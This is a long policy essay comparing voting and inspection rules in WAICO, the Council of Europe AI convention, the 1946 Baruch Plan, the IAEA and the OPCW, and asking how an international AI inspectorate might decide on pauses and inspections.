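Its voting rule makes it much easier to adopt a decision than the rule in the weapons talks does. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the published agreement article by article. Every member has a seat on a Council, which can meet if two-thirds of the members attend. The Council decides by consensus, but if "every effort" to reach it fails, a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

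If all 38 signatories joined and attended, 26 votes would pass a proposal and 13 could defeat it. At a meeting with the minimum attendance of 26, 18 votes would be enough, less than half the membership. For the original 29 signatories, Magliveras calculates this minimum as 13 votes, but the correct figure is 14, because the quorum is 20 and two-thirds of 20 is more than 13. The number would fall further if some members present abstained and the Council, like the General Assembly, did not count abstentions.

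China has no veto under this rule, but it has other sources of influence because it proposed the organization and hosts its headquarters. The agreement also lets the Council accept money from governments, companies and individuals on top of members' annual dues. A rich member could therefore pay for the projects it likes without extra votes, though the Council must approve each contribution.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily (北京日报), and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify. Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business outlet, reported his remarks and described the organization as still being set up. If only two other states follow, WAICO will begin with three members and a quorum of two. A single vote could then carry a decision, as Magliveras warns, but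 only if the other member present abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. A body of three would still be a poor forum for global governance.

A member can leave WAICO with at least a year's notice, but it still has to pay what it owes. Weaker states tend to want this kind of exit when others can outvote them. The right to leave may matter more if the Council starts making binding rules. Magliveras thinks it could do so without a new treaty, although the functions he lists mostly involve coordination and practical help. In his commentary, he does not mention an end date or discuss how members can amend the agreement.

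### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, took the opposite approach to membership with its binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The aim, according to the preamble, is to cooperate with other states "that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). States outside Europe that helped draft the convention, including the United States, Canada and Japan, can join on the same terms as the Council's members.

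| | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | Five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members |
| How the members decide | Consensus, then two-thirds of those present and voting | The parties adopt their rules of procedure by consensus |
| Admission of other states | Open to all, with the Council's approval | By invitation, if every party consents |
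| Notice for leaving | At least one year | About three months |

Amending the convention is harder than running it. The Committee of Ministers, in which all 46 governments sit, has to approve an amendment, and every party must accept the amendment before it takes effect, so any party can block a change. The convention has no end date, so a provision that AI has made obsolete would remain in force until the last party agreed to change it. The convention reduces this risk by setting broad principles, such as transparency and accountability, and leaving technical details to national law.

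The convention is also the only case here in which the United States took part. During the drafting, the United States and several other countries pressed for looser duties on private companies. The final text requires governments to apply its principles to their own use of AI. For companies, each government can either apply the same obligations or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The Biden administration signed the convention the day it opened for signature. By Magliveras's count, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026 and none had ratified.

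### What wide support can replace

The UN panel has the backing of 117 governments, and China's Shanghai organization has the backing of 38. Both were formed without the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Whether other governments' support makes up for its absence depends on what each body is trying to do.

WAICO's training programmes can largely work without the United States. Kenya can send engineers to a course in Shanghai whether or not Washington approves. Many of the members have joined to get access to technology, and China can supply a good deal of it. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories hold nearly half of the world's population and territory. Ordinary population figures put their share of the population closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. SESEC also notes that most of the members have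 limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones.

Technical standards are probably the best argument for going ahead without the United States government. A company that wants to sell in many countries has a reason to meet the standards those countries use, even if its own government had no part in them. Philippe Metzger, who runs the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, told the Geneva meeting that standards bring credibility and access to markets. But a company can leave a small market or offer it a different product, so this pressure works best when large economies adopt the same standard. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have joined a new UN commission on AI, Stokel-Walker reports, though neither the American nor the Chinese government has. The commission cannot make rules. It is modeled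 on a UN commission on broadband, founded in 2010, which has spent 15 years encouraging governments and companies to extend internet access. About a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

The scientific panel can publish without American consent, and scientists everywhere can use its work. But the panel itself has warned about late evidence, and the American absence makes that problem harder to solve. Companies hold some of the most useful evidence, which concerns their newest systems, including unreleased ones. The American government could require them to share it with the panel, while most of the 117 states that voted for the panel could do so only by making disclosure a condition of doing business in their markets.

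A majority of states is least useful for limiting what the leading developers may build. The 163 states that voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026 could not get the word "negotiate" into the mandate in Geneva, and a majority in the Assembly has no more power over an American AI laboratory. If the other states agreed on a limit among themselves, it would bind their own developers but not the strongest competitors, which would give some of those states a reason to break the agreement.

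Even so, states would not necessarily do better to wait for the United States. The European convention's drafters accepted weaker duties for companies partly to bring the United States in, but two years after signing the convention, the country had not ratified it.

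## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the AI proposals that revive its ban on vetoes

In June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, on condition that no state could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. This authority would have been far stronger than any international body the United States now rejects. The Soviet Union refused. The plan has become a model for campaigners who want a treaty on advanced AI, and some of them want to copy its ban on vetoes.

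### The American plan

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. Dean Acheson of the State Department led a committee on the American position, with technical advice from a board under David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company. They concluded that inspections alone could not control atomic energy, because many of the steps toward a bomb are also steps toward a power plant. They recommended that an international authority take over the uranium mines and the dangerous plants.

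President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the Commission. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, Baruch kept much of the Acheson-Lilienthal design. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would itself be proof of a violation. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

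Baruch's main addition to Acheson and Lilienthal's report was punishment for violations. Their groups had deliberately left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Baruch listed five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and seizure of one of the authority's plants, and wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance. The gravest penalty was war, which the Security Council would have to authorize and any permanent member could veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the Commission, stressing that he wanted to remove the veto only for this problem. He warned that "to delay may be to die", because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared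 in secret.

In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) describes a later American memorandum that set out the procedure. The Security Council would still decide how to respond to serious violations, but without vetoes. The Americans argued that this did not weaken the great powers' position in the UN, since each state would join the treaty freely. At the time, a Council decision needed seven of the eleven votes. If that threshold had stayed, seven states could have authorized a war against the Soviet Union without its being able to veto the decision.

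The United States had itself wanted a veto when states negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, because the administration would not let the UN order American forces into action without American consent. By 1946 the United States could usually count on most of the votes in UN bodies, so it risked much less than the Soviet Union by giving up the veto.

### The Soviet reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament first. States would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written to draw lessons for AI, that each country would punish violators under its own laws. Gromyko's only direct response to Baruch concerned the veto. *Russian Views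 on Atomic Energy* (1946), in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, quotes him as wanting to keep the veto "in any circumstances".

By the end of the year, the Soviet position on inspections had softened. Gromyko agreed that inspection bodies could decide by majority "in appropriate cases", according to Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a New York Herald Tribune report. He still insisted on a veto over sanctions. Wu suggests that Baruch may have missed an opportunity to explore what "appropriate cases" meant and move the argument to the inspectors' powers, a less sensitive subject.

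Baruch pressed for a vote instead, and on 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report recommended a treaty with no veto to protect a wilful violator. Gromyko objected that this amounted to revising the UN Charter, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have let the Soviet Union support the rest of the report, but he did not press the idea. Time's *Atomic Age* reports that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about American inflexibility, yet all three voted with the United States. Gromyko could therefore see that without a veto his country would probably lose such votes, even when other governments had doubts about the American position.

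### A veto over punishment and a veto over the treaty

Baruch wanted to abolish the veto on punishing states that joined the treaty and then broke it. His plan left states free to refuse the treaty, and no UN voting rule could have taken that freedom away.

The December 1946 vote took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which could only make recommendations. Later accounts often confuse the Commission with the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, place the vote in the Council and describe the two abstentions as an effective veto. After the vote, the Commission's report went to the Council, where the Soviet veto applied as usual. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the Commission reported a stalemate. The following month, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the majority's plan. The General Assembly endorsed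 the plan that November by a large majority, but the United States would not give up its bombs under a treaty that left the Soviet Union free to build some. The talks ended in 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

Baruch's ban on vetoes could only have helped once the Soviet Union had joined, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to stay out.

### "Paper talk"

When Baruch first raised the idea of sanctions, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups opposed it unanimously. They thought their own plan would provide enough warning. If a government threw out the authority's staff and seized a plant, everyone would know at once, and the government would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other states could use that year to respond, by conventional war if necessary. Lilienthal admitted that the plan offered only a warning, but he and Acheson considered absolute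 security unattainable. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months and that the public should know how little it was worth.

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, publicly attacked the veto clause in September 1946. He argued that once a state had violated the treaty, the others would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, so a Security Council veto would be meaningless.

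Acheson was blunter in private. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American diplomat's record from November 1946, has him dismissing the talk of enforcement as "paper talk". Americans expected that any violator would be the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, Acheson said, the world would split into two blocs and there would be war, whatever the treaty said about voting. He thought Baruch had drawn the United States into an insoluble problem by insisting on enforcement. He also doubted that a majority could govern against so large a minority. In his view, a government needs the acceptance of about 95% of its people and stops working when 20% refuse to go along.

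Acheson's argument is convincing when the violator is a superpower, but weaker when it is a small country with a powerful ally. He set that case aside because small powers were "not our problem". A Soviet veto could not have physically stopped the United States from acting against a Soviet ally. But the action would have lacked the Council's authority, and hesitant governments could have used that as a reason to stay out. Russia's 2024 veto of the North Korea panel protected a friendly state in a similar way.

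Baruch's clause was also easy for the Soviet Union to attack. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control in the State Department and whom Wu quotes, concluded that it let Soviet diplomats oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the UN Charter in public rather than explain why they did not want foreign inspectors.

### Other reasons for the failure

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without its ban on vetoes. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

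The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether safeguards or disarmament should come first. The United States would keep its bombs until it judged that safeguards were working, but never specified when that would be. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Bechhoefer considered this perhaps their most fundamental disagreement.

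The order of the steps also favoured the United States if the process broke down. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up anything comparable. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have kept its bombs and learned a good deal about its rival. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The plan removed the Soviet Union's formal veto over punishment but left the United States with a default outcome it could easily accept.

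Inspection was just as difficult. The United States wanted enough access to be sure no one was building a bomb in secret, but Soviet leaders thought foreigners with that much access would discover the Soviet Union's military weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied both sides.

It isn't clear that either government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union was developing its own bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or even desirable.

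### Why AI campaigners want no national veto

One reason to ban vetoes in an AI body is that a violator should not judge its own case. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which looks for lessons in nuclear inspections, notes that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves or their allies from sanctions. It recommends that AI bodies have safeguards against this.

An AI treaty could address part of the problem with a narrower rule, requiring a state accused of a violation to abstain from every vote on it so that it could not veto action against itself. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, though not when it imposes sanctions or authorizes force. Under the narrower rule, the other great powers would keep their vetoes in cases that did not involve them and could still use them to protect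 their allies.

Baruch also argued that delay can be fatal. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), endorses this argument in *Cold War to Code War* (2024). It argues that removing the veto would have allowed the UN to punish violations swiftly and effectively.

Acheson's reply partly applies here too, since a quick vote leads to quick punishment only if some states are willing to carry it out. States might also have less time to respond than they would have had with the atomic plants, because a developer that already has enough chips can start a forbidden training run without seizing or building anything. If the run takes weeks, even a majority vote could come too late, so the treaty would have to let inspectors order a halt on their own authority.

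A veto doesn't always favour the violator. If a treaty forbids a kind of training unless its members agree to allow it, a single veto keeps the ban in place. Without vetoes, a majority could lift the ban over the objections of the most cautious states. The argument that vetoes cause delay supports removing them from decisions to stop dangerous work, but not from decisions to let work begin.

Campaigners also worry that one country can block a treaty for everyone, as Russia and a few others have done for years in the weapons talks in Geneva. Baruch's plan left this kind of veto in place. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has the most detailed proposal for getting around it.

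### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, convened the coalition in July 2024. It has ten member organizations, including the campaign group PauseAI, and about 40 advisers. It wants a treaty to create an agency that sets and enforces safety standards, a publicly controlled AI laboratory costing several hundred billion dollars, and a computer security agency. Guerreschi reported in early 2026 that the coalition had received $60,000 in total. He also lists prominent people who have praised the Baruch Plan as a model but have not joined the coalition, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

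In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi blames the Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 on the need to satisfy all five permanent members of the Security Council. He proposes a constituent assembly that would write a founding charter and decide by vote. As few as seven states from different parts of the world would agree on its mandate and rules, then invite the rest. The process would seek the great powers' approval but could start without it.

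The model is the American constitution. The Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement among the thirteen states, required every state to approve any amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked one that would have allowed a tax on imports. The 1787 Philadelphia convention avoided this rule by writing a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had accepted it. Rhode Island sent no delegates and did not ratify until 1790, after the US Senate voted to cut off its trade.

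But Rhode Island was a small state that depended on its neighbours. The likely holdouts from an AI treaty are the United States and China, where most leading developers are, and seven smaller countries could not put much pressure on either. Guerreschi hopes to include states that supply essential parts of the AI industry, such as Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines for producing them. That would give the assembly some leverage, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and is unlikely to use its chips against American wishes.

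He also points to the International Criminal Court, which small states and campaigners did much to create. More than 120 countries have joined it, but the United States, China, Russia and India have not. The court can still try people from the countries that accept it, but a limit on superintelligence would do little good if it did not cover the two countries most likely to build it.

The proposed rules themselves contain a few vetoes. The United States and China could join only together, so either could keep the other out by refusing to join. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes until poorer countries caught up in literacy and internet access, within a fixed number of years. A great power that joined because of its extra votes would know roughly when it would lose them, and might insist on keeping them permanently.

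Guerreschi has since moved closer to the great powers. In January 2025, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* promised China, the United States and other powerful states more say in writing the treaty, for the sake of "geopolitical realism". He still warned against leaving the text to Washington and Beijing, because other countries would not obey strict bans they had not helped draft. By early 2026 the coalition was trying to persuade President Trump, through his advisers, to lead a treaty jointly with President Xi. Guerreschi now argued that a treaty signed by a hundred other nations would not matter without those two, and that the outcome was "all in the hands of two men". This is probably a more accurate view of where the power lies, but relying on the two presidents restores the veto that the constituent assembly was supposed to avoid, and his warning about other countries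 still applies.

### Would the great powers join?

The main objection to all these proposals is that great powers will not join a body that can outvote them on their security. The United States refused to do so in 1945, and the Soviet Union refused in 1946. In 2026 the United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel on AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, and notes that the Global Digital Compact does not mention an AI agency.

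A ban on vetoes is harder to accept for a country that expects to be behind technologically. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would preserve the American lead over China, much as the early stages of Baruch's plan would have preserved the American nuclear monopoly. If the treaty also banned vetoes, China would have to trust a majority to treat it fairly while it was behind.

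ControlAI takes the reply seriously and reads the failure of 1946 as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. It recommends building trust first, through measures such as outside audits of AI systems and shared technical standards. Its example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some nuclear weapons and checked each other's compliance largely by satellite. Neither country could outvote the other in those talks, so the example supports ControlAI's case for verification better than any case for removing the veto.

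ControlAI also calls the power that states give up in arms control "largely symbolic". This is hard to reconcile with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have required the Soviet Union to abandon a bomb it was three years from testing.

Great powers object to some kinds of vote more than others. Even Gromyko accepted majority decisions by inspectors, and today the United States, Russia and China all belong to the IAEA, whose board can find a country in violation by vote. An AI treaty could likewise have inspections and findings decided by majority, while leaving each state free to choose its response. This is close to what Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. Majority voting would prevent a violator from blocking the evidence against it, but would not guarantee that anyone acted on that evidence.

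A great power would give up its veto only if it feared its rivals' AI projects, or its own, more than being outvoted. American officials in 1946 mostly did not feel that way about the bomb, because they expected to stay ahead. If the United States and China believed that neither could control a superintelligence, staying ahead would matter much less and a shared limit would be more attractive. They might still disagree about whom to trust to enforce it.

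## Majority votes in the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The United States, Russia and China already belong to two inspectorates in which none of them has a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of its inspections, but an AI inspectorate would also need voting rules.

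### Seats instead of vetoes

The IAEA has about 180 members, and its 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board also picks the most advanced country in that region. In practice, this fills thirteen seats. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region. Those 22 serve for two years and cannot serve two terms in a row.

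Each governor on the IAEA's board has one vote. The *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the director general, change the rules or reopen a question within four months of settling it. Almost everything else, including a finding that a country has broken its obligations, needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If only the minimum of 24 governors attended and half abstained, seven governors could find a country in violation.

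The leading nuclear countries protected themselves with guaranteed seats on the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, argued over the Board's membership in 1956. An early draft gave ten of sixteen seats to the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. Burma feared a "monopoly", and India's delegate warned of a new "colonial situation". Belgium, then a major source of uranium, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. The twelve settled on a Board of 23, which later amendments enlarged to 35.

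Changing the Board's size has become very difficult. In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase to 43 seats, but two-thirds of all members must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and Mayhew finds that this one was still not in force in 2026. The holders of the designated seats can change more easily, because the Statute describes the countries that should hold them instead of naming them. An AI body could do the same for the leading AI countries, whose ranking might change faster than members could ratify a new list.

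### Six votes on Iran

The Board usually adopts resolutions by consensus and treats a vote as a last resort. Iran's nuclear programme has often forced it to vote.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
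| 20 November 2025 | Demands full cooperation with inspectors | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Tells Iran to declare its enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In 2005 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, backed by the United States, tried to get the IAEA Board of Governors to send Iran's case to the Security Council immediately. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, this was too controversial, so they accepted a resolution that found Iran in non-compliance without saying when the Board would report it to the Council. Only Venezuela voted against, while Russia and China abstained.

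Russia and China, which had earlier abstained, voted in favour in February 2006. Only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against (IAEA, 2006). The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions.

The second round of votes had much less effect. UN Geneva (2025) reported the new finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. When the Board demanded full cooperation that November, Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at those sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

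In September 2026, Russia, China and Niger voted against reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, but were easily outnumbered. The next step was up to the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, so Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* called the move largely symbolic. Eight days later, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, even though 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). That draft concerned the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions, not the IAEA's report, but the vetoes suggest how the two would vote on new penalties.

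Although the Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, the Board has held a separate vote before reporting Iran, more than four months after the first finding against it and fifteen months after the second. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* confirms that the 2026 report required a separate resolution. Because the Statute sets no deadline, supporters of a finding can wait until they have more votes or until diplomacy has failed. Drafters who want a report to follow automatically from a finding need to include a deadline.

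Without the Security Council, the Board can suspend the agency's assistance to a violator, ask for the return of materials the agency has supplied, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the country's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. None of these measures would get an inspector into a site that Iran has closed. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the agency still cannot verify what happened to that uranium.

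The 2005 finding against Iran had more effect than the 2025 one because the great powers soon agreed on how to respond. When they disagree, a finding may still persuade individual governments to impose their own sanctions, and it leaves the accused country's allies defending a violation on the record. These effects are useful, but considerably less so than enforcement.

### Inspections that go ahead by default

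The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has an inspection procedure that is even harder to block. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's director-general gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop it, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* adds that the Council's deliberations must not delay the inspectors. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

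Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, the default is the opposite, and no inspection takes place unless enough members vote for it. A party that suspects a secret nuclear test can request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours.

Blocking a chemical weapons inspection takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the council's 41 members rounded up. The inspection therefore goes ahead if any 11 members vote against blocking it, abstain or are absent. In the test ban council, an inspection needs 30 votes to be approved, so it cannot go ahead if 22 of the 51 members decline to approve it.

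| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 (76%) | 30 (59%) |
| Members whose inaction preserves it | 11 (27%) | 22 (43%) |

If the accuser and the accused both sit on the chemical weapons council, only 39 members can vote. Blocking an inspection still takes three-quarters of the full council, so the inspection proceeds if at least nine of the 39 don't vote to block it.

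These rules can produce opposite results when many states abstain to avoid taking sides. Suppose the two councils split in the same proportions as the IAEA Board did in June 2025, when 19 of 35 governors voted in favour, three voted against and most of the rest abstained. In the test ban council, an inspection would get about 28 votes, two short of the number required, so it would not go ahead even though supporters outnumbered opponents six to one. In the chemical council, opponents would have about four of the 31 votes needed to block an inspection, so it would go ahead.

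In the test ban talks, China pushed hardest for requiring the council to approve each inspection, while the United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council stopped them. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise. A reasonable argument for it is that a false accusation could give foreign inspectors a look at a military site. The test ban's global network of seismic and other sensors would also give other states some evidence without an inspection. But sensors alone may not show whether a small underground explosion was nuclear, and in those cases a cautious council could leave the suspicion unresolved.

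The test ban rule has never been used because the treaty is not in force. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The IAEA's founders avoided this problem by requiring only 18 ratifications for its Statute, including any three of five named powers. The Statute took effect nine months after it opened for signature.

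### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The voting rule cannot be the obstacle, since the Council has had no request to block.

Diplomats and analysts have offered several explanations for why no state has requested an inspection. The accuser has to make its case in public, which may expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state had time to clean up, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to be innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. States can take the gentler step of asking for clarification, directly or through the Council, and the OPCW has sent special missions where a government agreed to receive them. As the years pass without a request, making the first one looks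 like a more serious step, and some officials and analysts have warned that a procedure nobody uses will stop deterring violations.

Syria was probably the best opportunity for a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States and its allies bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Syria would have clearly violated the convention by refusing. But an inspection would have depended on the Syrian government letting inspectors in, and the allies also wanted to punish the attack, which an inspection could not do.

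The IAEA avoids part of this problem because its inspectors visit nuclear sites routinely. If they find something wrong, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the Board, so no government has to make the first accusation. An AI treaty could let its own staff start an inspection. Its drafters might still want to keep the right of members to demand one, since a government may know about a secret data centre that the inspectors don't.

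### The vote to name culprits

For several years the OPCW could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed some attacks on the Syrian government and others on Islamic State. Its mandate had an end date, and Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

The team's supporters then took the question to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. On 27 June 2018, at a special session the United Kingdom had requested, the parties voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision also let the staff help other countries, at their request, investigate attacks on their own territory. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those that voted no.

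Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the majority had in effect rewritten the convention without amending it. This is a serious legal objection, because an amendment would have been much harder to pass. The majority replied that the convention already required the parties to promote compliance, which is difficult to do without identifying violators.

The 2018 vote weakened the OPCW's practice of deciding almost everything by consensus. That November, Russia and China opposed the budget that paid for the new investigators, and lost by 99 votes to 27. In 2020 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights a year later, by 87 votes to 15. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council for the first time.

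Whether the majority vote was worth breaking consensus depends on how much that consensus mattered. The investigators officially recorded who was responsible when the Security Council could not. Their findings did not lead to UN sanctions, and inspectors got much freer access to Syria only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. States sometimes leave after losing important votes, but Russia stayed in the convention and continued to object.

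### Who would vote in an "IAEA for AI"?

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders made the best-known call for an AI authority like the IAEA. They wrote that superintelligence projects would eventually need one, with the power to inspect AI systems and check them against safety standards. They did not say which governments would run it or how those governments would vote.

More detailed plans often focus on what the body would inspect. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals published since 2023. Most would apply extra rules to developers whose AI models are trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes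 would oversee audits of models above the threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

This outline leaves the voting rule open. If the American institute thought a model was safe and the British one did not, the treaty would have to specify whether one institute could order a pause or most of them had to agree. Another proposal in the review, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would prohibit AI above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist. Someone would have to decide when the controls were adequate, and a veto over that decision would prolong the ban.

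The idea of an international AI organization is older than these plans. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposed a forum for discussion and standard-setting that would include companies and academics as well as governments. It left open whether a new or existing organization should take on the role. Such a body can use a loose decision rule as long as its standards are voluntary, though its founders would still have to decide whether companies get a vote. An inspectorate that can halt a company's work needs a more exact rule. Two draft treaties against superintelligence try to provide one, but most general calls for an "IAEA for AI" do not.

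AI governors would often have to vote on weaker evidence than nuclear ones do. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. Tests cannot currently certify that an AI model is safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note, and a model that shows a dangerous skill in a test may not be dangerous in practice. Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of this uncertainty. In the review's account, Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe, while Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that one is dangerous enough to justify a pause. When a council's members are divided, its default outcome decides who bears that burden. Under a rule like the test ban's, a risky training run would continue until enough governors voted to inspect it.

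The chemical procedure would also be too slow for some AI violations. After inspectors reach the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. Traces of a nerve agent can survive that long, but a developer could delete a model in minutes. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably need to monitor large data centres permanently, as the IAEA does with cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and hold votes only on disputes over what the monitoring found.

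Great powers would also find it harder to accept the IAEA's voting rules for AI than for nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the five permanent members of the Security Council as nuclear-weapon states, and their inspection agreements with the IAEA are voluntary and limited, so the Board's findings mainly threaten other countries. But an AI inspectorate would spend much of its time inspecting the United States and China.

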